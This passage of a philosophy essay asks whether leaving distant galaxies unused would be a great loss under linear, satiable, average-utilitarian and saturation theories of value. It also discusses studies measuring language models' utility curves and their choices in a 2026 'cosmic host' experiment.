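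Ordinary requests could also lead an AI to seek resources in distant galaxies. An AI told to keep someone's family as safe as possible would have the same reason to gather resources as the AI protecting common-sense utopia. A sensible assistant would presumably realise that the person hadn't meant that, or would ask. But a request to do something sensible with the galaxies would leave most of the decision to the AI's own leanings.

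### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure those leanings. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), they made language models choose between pairs of outcomes, including different numbers of lives, and looked for a formula that would predict the choices. This one often fitted very well:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives or other units, and a and b are constants that depend on the units. On this curve, going from ten lives to a hundred adds as much value as going from a billion to ten billion. If the same curve applied to galaxies, a thousand galaxies for certain would be worth as much as a coin toss between one and a million. With a linear preference, the toss would be worth about 500,000 galaxies for certain. An AI that followed the curve would avoid big gambles, but no number of galaxies would be enough for it, because another one would always add some value.

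In *Utility Engineering*, language models had to choose one outcome each time, so the test couldn't distinguish a preference from the lack of one. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But when other researchers offered GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently valued human lives equally.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar flattening for money. Models rated how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. For all nine models with standard post-training, each extra pound made less difference than the last, and the effect was stronger than in a standard estimate for humans, where value grows as the amount raised to the power 0.88. If the human curve extended to galaxies, twenty billion of them would still be over a billion times as valuable as one, whereas the logarithmic curve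 adds only about 24 times the constant a. The two curves look fairly similar over small amounts, so answers about a few pounds are very weak evidence about galaxies.

Different models also seem to have rather similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models with people on ten dimensions of value and found that the models clustered near the edge of the human range and varied less than any human population. *Utility Engineering* had already found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. So if billions of owners asked AI to choose for them, they might get nearly identical answers. But neither study covered space, and models with similar everyday values could still disagree about how to use galaxies.

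Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced alien civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks such a host probably exists and that a superintelligent AI should respect its norms. If so, some galaxies that no human has a view about may matter to the host, and an AI could use that as a reason to choose between options that humans regard as tied. But the AI would have to guess what the host wants, because nobody knows.

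*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, an online report of experiments from early 2026, tested whether written principles could make models defer to the host. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six AI delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a representative of the host, drew up the principles. Models then read 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, and chose between putting human welfare first, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms.

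Without added principles, Claude Opus 4.6 put human welfare first in 53% of its answers, reducing suffering in 40% and cosmic norms in 7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose to reduce suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18% of the time, more than the Claude and GPT models. When the models were given principles that treated the host as 90% likely to exist, Gemini's figure rose by 17 percentage points, but Opus 4.6's by only 3.

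With 30 stories, a 3-point difference amounts to one changed answer, and most of the results come from three runs. Language models also wrote the stories and the principles, so the tests may partly measure how models respond to model-written science fiction. In one story, the principles made several models less likely to follow cosmic norms, because the principles also prioritized preventing severe suffering and the cosmic option involved trillions of suffering simulated beings. The models' answers therefore seem to have depended on at least some of the details.

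The models also discussed the host at length. They tended to recommend restraint, such as not broadcasting humanity's location and not expanding aggressively, partly because hostile aliens might notice. An AI that left the galaxies alone for this reason might decide to use them if it became confident that nobody else was out there.

None of these tests had models decide what to do with a lifeless galaxy that humans had no view about, with doing nothing as an option. The answers can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, chose cosmic norms less often and human welfare more often than its predecessor.

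## Whether value keeps growing with the resources used

An AI might leave twenty billion galaxies idle because nobody gave it a use for them, or fill them with machinery because a reward model scored the machinery too highly. How much is lost depends on how much value those galaxies could have added to what people already had in the Milky Way. Under the satiable formula n/(n + 1), the Milky Way alone provides half of all possible value, so the other galaxies could at most have doubled it. On a linear view, they could have made the future twenty billion times as good. Two people who agree about what the AI did could therefore disagree by a factor of ten billion about how much better the future could have been.

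Bostrom's argument works only if some part of the good keeps growing as people fill more galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a great future is still very hard to reach on most theories on which value stops growing.

### A scale made of gambles

They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a value of 1. They value any other future by finding the gamble between these two that is exactly as good as having that future for certain. If the gamble is a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, the future is worth 0.3.

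Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. They call a theory of value *easygoing* if people could quite easily end up with a mostly great future without anyone aiming for the best one, and *fussy* if the chance of that is very low, say below 1%. Common sense seems easygoing, since few people would swap common-sense utopia for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction.

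Linear theories are fussy because a future comes close to the best possible only if people use most of the reachable resources and use them in nearly the best way. The second requirement follows because, on a linear theory, each parcel of matter contributes its value independently of the others. Some arrangement of matter must then produce the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible.

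This makes the target narrow only if nearly all other arrangements are far less valuable, and the evidence for that is fairly weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. They also quote Dostoevsky, who said a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. These reports suggest that experiences vary a lot within one human brain, but they are weak evidence about what someone could do with a galaxy.

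### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Unused galaxies could still matter even if value has an upper limit. If the limit applies to the whole universe, other civilisations count towards it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are very likely vast numbers of alien civilisations, because the part of the universe we can observe is probably a tiny fraction of the whole.

If the formula is still n/(n + 1) but aliens elsewhere already have 10¹⁵ flourishing galaxies, humans add about 10⁻³⁰ to the value of the universe by filling one galaxy and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ by filling twenty billion. The second figure is twenty billion times the first, to within a few thousandths of a percent. This is because humans could only move the universe along a tiny stretch of the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. The theory that gave the Milky Way half of all possible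 value therefore now has almost the same implications as a linear theory.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a similar result for theories that don't simply add up each person's contribution. The best known is average utilitarianism, on which the value of a world is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create 10¹⁷ more people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, the first option is better, because it gives an average of 2 and the second gives about 1.5.

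If there are also 10²⁰ other beings who will exist whatever we do and whose wellbeing averages 0, raising the wellbeing of the ten billion people gives an average of 0.0000000002, while creating the new people gives about 0.0015. With so large a background population, every option changes the average only slightly, and the ranking depends on how far each new person's wellbeing is above or below the background average, added up over all the new people. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism then ranks options as a critical-level view would, with the threshold at the background average. They prove the same for theories on which extra lives count for less and less as the population grows.

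They get a large background population from past animals on Earth, without counting aliens. On conservative assumptions, about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived here in the last 500 million years. Counting only mammals, and weighting each by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, still gives the equivalent of more than a thousand times the present human population. In one of their examples, humanity can either survive to produce 10¹⁷ future people or raise the wellbeing of ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian should consider survival about twice as valuable as the improvement. With 10¹³ background beings, the ratio rises to about 4,000, and with 10²⁰ it rises to about 40 million.

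An average utilitarian could reply that we should ignore everyone our choices can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people who hold the same theory and know the same facts to work against each other, because what each can still affect depends on when they act.

Earth's past animals make survival important on this theory, but they give little reason to use distant galaxies. At ten billion people per star, a galaxy of a hundred billion stars would hold 10²¹ people at once, twice as many as all those vertebrates. If the animals average 0 and the people 2, a single generation in one galaxy would raise the overall average to about 1.3, and a hundred generations would raise it to 1.99. The remaining galaxies could then add almost nothing, because the average can't exceed 2. An average utilitarian would regard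 the unused galaxies as an enormous loss only if there were a great many aliens. And if the aliens were happier than humans, adding happy humans would lower the average, so it would be better to leave the galaxies empty. Tarsney and Thomas say that nobody knows how happy alien civilisations would be.

### A limit on what humanity can add

Another kind of theory limits the value that humanity itself can contribute, regardless of what happens elsewhere. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia could already be halfway to it. How the theory rates that utopia then depends on how it combines good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives full of suffering.

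Suppose x units of good have a value of x/(x + 1) and x units of bad have a value of −x/(x + 1). One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 of good and none of bad. A theory can value the good and the bad separately and then add the two values, or it can subtract the units of bad from the units of good and apply the formula for good to what remains.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
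|---|---|---|
| Count separately | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Net first | value of 9 = 0.90 | 0.83 |

Counting good and bad separately makes a theory extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Let one unit be a star system's worth, so that common-sense utopia scores 0.5, and suppose humanity fills all 10²² stars in reach. If one system is full of suffering and the rest flourish, the total is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, no better than common-sense utopia, and with two such systems it is worse. Limiting how much bad things can count also has an awful consequence, because in a world already full of suffering, a small good could justify adding vastly more. Without that limit, a handful of bad systems would make the whole future worse than extinction.

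Netting first avoids this sensitivity, but it implies that a future with a million galaxies of suffering and a million equally weighty galaxies of flourishing is as good as extinction, because the two cancel out. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then raises the future's value to 0.5, though hardly anyone would think one star system could make that much difference to two million galaxies. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, such a theory may also make extinction preferable, since a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

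Another problem with both versions is that they can rank one gamble above a second that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. They measure only the difference humans make, not how good the universe ends up.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only easygoing theories are those that net good against bad first and set a low limit on humanity's contribution, and that these are a narrow and implausible group. The objections to them are serious, but the number of fussy branches in a classification is little evidence of how likely each branch is to be true. More importantly, "fussy" covers two very different complaints. Common-sense utopia falls short on a linear theory because it is small, whereas on a theory that counts good and bad separately, its size is hardly a problem and the danger is in expanding. With the figures above, filling the other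 stars would be an improvement only if the suffering there came to less than one star system's worth in 10²². Someone who held that theory might be relieved if an AI left the galaxies alone.

### People who have no ranking

The classification needs a complete ranking of futures, which Ben doesn't have. He might prefer common-sense utopia to a 5% chance of the best feasible future, and prefer a 95% chance of that future to common-sense utopia, but have no preference when the chance is in between. Common-sense utopia then has no single value for him, so by his standards an AI that stopped there might have achieved anything from 5% to 95% of what was possible, and no further calculation will narrow that range. The preferences of someone who has never thought about the question may not set even a range.

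An AI also can't treat a lack of interest in galaxies as a satiable preference, which would give it a definite reason to reject a risky plan to fill them. The classification still helps us work out how large a loss would be if a particular theory were correct, or if people came to accept it after reflecting, but it can't establish that an AI wasted anything by people's current standards.

Tarsney and Thomas leave incomplete and person-affecting theories for future research, so their result doesn't reach Ben or Narveson either.

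### The gambling objection

The main reason to want a limit on value is that linear theories imply we should take appalling gambles. On a linear theory, common-sense utopia around one star out of 10²² is worth about 10⁻²² as much as the best future, so a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is nearly 10¹⁷ times as good. Even without tiny probabilities, a linear theory implies that an 80% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a civilisation ten times the size is better than keeping what we have, though most people would think it monstrous to take that bet.

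Present-day choices may already involve such gambles. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) models attempts to improve the far future when our influence fades with time. If we simply maximise expected value, the case for focusing on the far future holds up well, but on some plausible assumptions it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

Defenders of linear value can answer with a series of small steps. Swapping a good outcome for a 99.9% chance of one ten times as good seems sensible, and the swap can be repeated. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²². A critic who finds the last gamble absurd has to say which swap was the mistake. In practice, we would run out of stars long before the 50,000th swap. Going from one solar system to 10²² takes only 22 tenfold steps, and the chance of success would still be 97.8%, which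 many people might accept.

Someone could also believe that twice as many happy lives are twice as good and still refuse to bet humanity's survival on getting them. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale can't represent this position. Because it defines value by the gambles a theory recommends, it would count the person's caution as a belief that extra lives matter less. The distinction matters for an AI that already has the galaxies safely in reach. It can fill them without betting anything, so the person's dislike of gambling gives it no reason to leave them empty.

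### Making room for variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes a theory that MacAskill has been developing with Tarsney. On this theory, additional lives of a similar kind add less and less value. The theory is motivated by an objection to almost every existing theory, on which the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to find whichever mind produces the most value per unit of resources and make as many copies of it as possible. MacAskill thinks a world of varied and excellent lives would be better, even if everyone in the world of copies were slightly happier.

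He pictures all the possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own point and, more faintly, the points around it. The first few experiences in a region make it much brighter, but later ones add less, and there is a maximum brightness that no number of experiences can reach. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

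In a simplified version, the wheel is a grid of nine squares. An experience lights its own square and the adjoining ones, and a square that receives x units of wellbeing has a brightness of x/(x + 1). If people have 600 units of one kind of experience, spread equally over six squares, the total brightness is 5.94 out of a possible 9. Another 600 units of the same kind would raise it only to 5.97, while 600 units of a kind on the opposite side of the grid would raise it to 8.93.

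Because total value has a limit, the theory doesn't favour ever-longer odds. It also gives a reason to stop the series of swaps, since beyond some point a tenfold increase could only add more of what is already abundant. And it avoids the repugnant conclusion if barely good experiences can light only a small part of the wheel. MacAskill admits that he included this last feature partly to avoid that conclusion.

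Whether the theory makes unused galaxies a great loss depends on details MacAskill hasn't settled. He suggests that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and as an illustration he supposes that bringing one form halfway to full brightness takes trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On those numbers, lighting the whole wheel halfway would take about 10⁶⁰ lives or experiences, spread evenly. If the theory counts lives, the 10⁵⁸ in Bostrom's estimate for the whole cosmic endowment would reach only about 1% of full brightness, and value would grow almost linearly until the whole endowment was used. If it counts experiences that last a second each, those lives contain about 3 × 10⁶⁷ experiences, and about 600 galaxies would be enough to get halfway. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences, though he doesn't say how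 long one lasts.

Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised some strong objections. One pointed out that giving one person a sweet could be better than giving endless people lives of bliss, if the sweet's taste were new and many people had already had that kind of bliss. Another said that moving from copies to variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody, since the people in a world don't experience its overall variety. A third asked why brightness should have a maximum. If it grew logarithmically instead, each tenfold increase would add the same amount, and the repugnant conclusion would return with bigger numbers.

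Readers also worried that in an infinite universe, aliens may already have lit every point, so filling our galaxies would add nothing. MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a universe, and leans towards a version of the mathematics in which additional lives still make an infinitely small difference. Full galaxies would then still rank above empty ones, but leaving them empty would lose too little value to be astronomical waste in the usual sense.

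MacAskill regards suffering as the theory's biggest problem. If the badness of suffering saturates too, adding an enormous amount of it can be almost harmless in a world that already has plenty of the same kind. If it doesn't, a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh a near-certain paradise, which brings back the problem of extreme gambles. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* presses this dilemma and also rejects the project behind the theory. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so a philosopher can't work out in advance which experiences are valuable. This is a good reason not to let an AI fill the galaxies according to MacAskill's theory, but it leaves open how much would be lost if nobody ever lived there to find out.

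### Not knowing which theory is right

Every theory here has serious problems, so a sensible person will probably be unsure which to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which a person considers three theories equally likely. The figure 0.0001 stands in for something very small.

| Future | Linear | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
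| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3, or about 0.53. So the person should consider it as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

This result depends on giving the best feasible future a value of 1 on all three theories, which the theories don't require. Each theory fixes only the ratios within its own column, so we could multiply a whole column by ten without changing what that theory recommends. We could instead assume that the theories agree about how much better common-sense utopia is than extinction, and give that utopia a value of 1 in every column. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear theory and 1.25 on each of the others, or about 3,334 on average.

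| What has the same value on all three theories | Chance of the best future that is as good as common-sense utopia |
|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 53% |
| The gap between extinction and the worst future | 40% |
| The gap between the worst and best futures | 40% |
| The gap between extinction and common-sense utopia | 0.03% |

The choice of scale can reverse a decision. For example, a cautious plan might have a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction, while a bold plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. The bold plan is far worse than extinction on the first scale, but more than nine times as good as the cautious plan on the last.

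Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first three scales because they depend on how big the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under those scales, someone who heard the news would have had to cut the weight of the linear theory in everyday choices to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. They prefer methods that give linear theories more influence over how good the future could be, but they don't push any strong conclusion.

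The last scale also has a drawback, because someone who had rejected linear value because of its gambles would end up taking them anyway. Even if they were only 1% confident in the linear theory, they would have to give up common-sense utopia for about a 1% chance of the best future. If we replaced 0.0001 with the more realistic 10⁻²², they would have to accept far worse odds.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a method that doesn't need a common scale. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Dai noticed in 2014 that the delegates might also make deals that depend on what the universe is like. Suppose Tom is a total utilitarian, Eve cares only about herself, and neither knows whether the universe can support a merely astronomical amount of computation or unimaginably more. They agree that if the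 universe is small, Tom will give Eve his $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with this because money could do much more good in the large universe.

If the delegates in one person's parliament had made the same deal, and the universe then turned out to be small, the total-utilitarian part would have given up its influence. The person should then care little about the galaxies within reach, even though twenty billion of them sounds like a lot. Dai found this hard to accept and still cared about astronomical waste. Nobody had made the deal, and it is unclear whether people should honour bargains that parts of them would have made if they had thought of it. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai allowed that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject the argument. But the problem is hard to dismiss, because a method that forbids such trades can lead a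 person to choose an option that is worse than another according to every theory they take seriously.

Even if the deal were binding, the galaxies might still be used. The part of a person that resembles Eve would have won control of twenty billion galaxies but would have little use for most of them. It could give the distant ones back to the total-utilitarian part in return for almost any small favour closer to home, much like the owners who might sell their galaxies to other people for very little.
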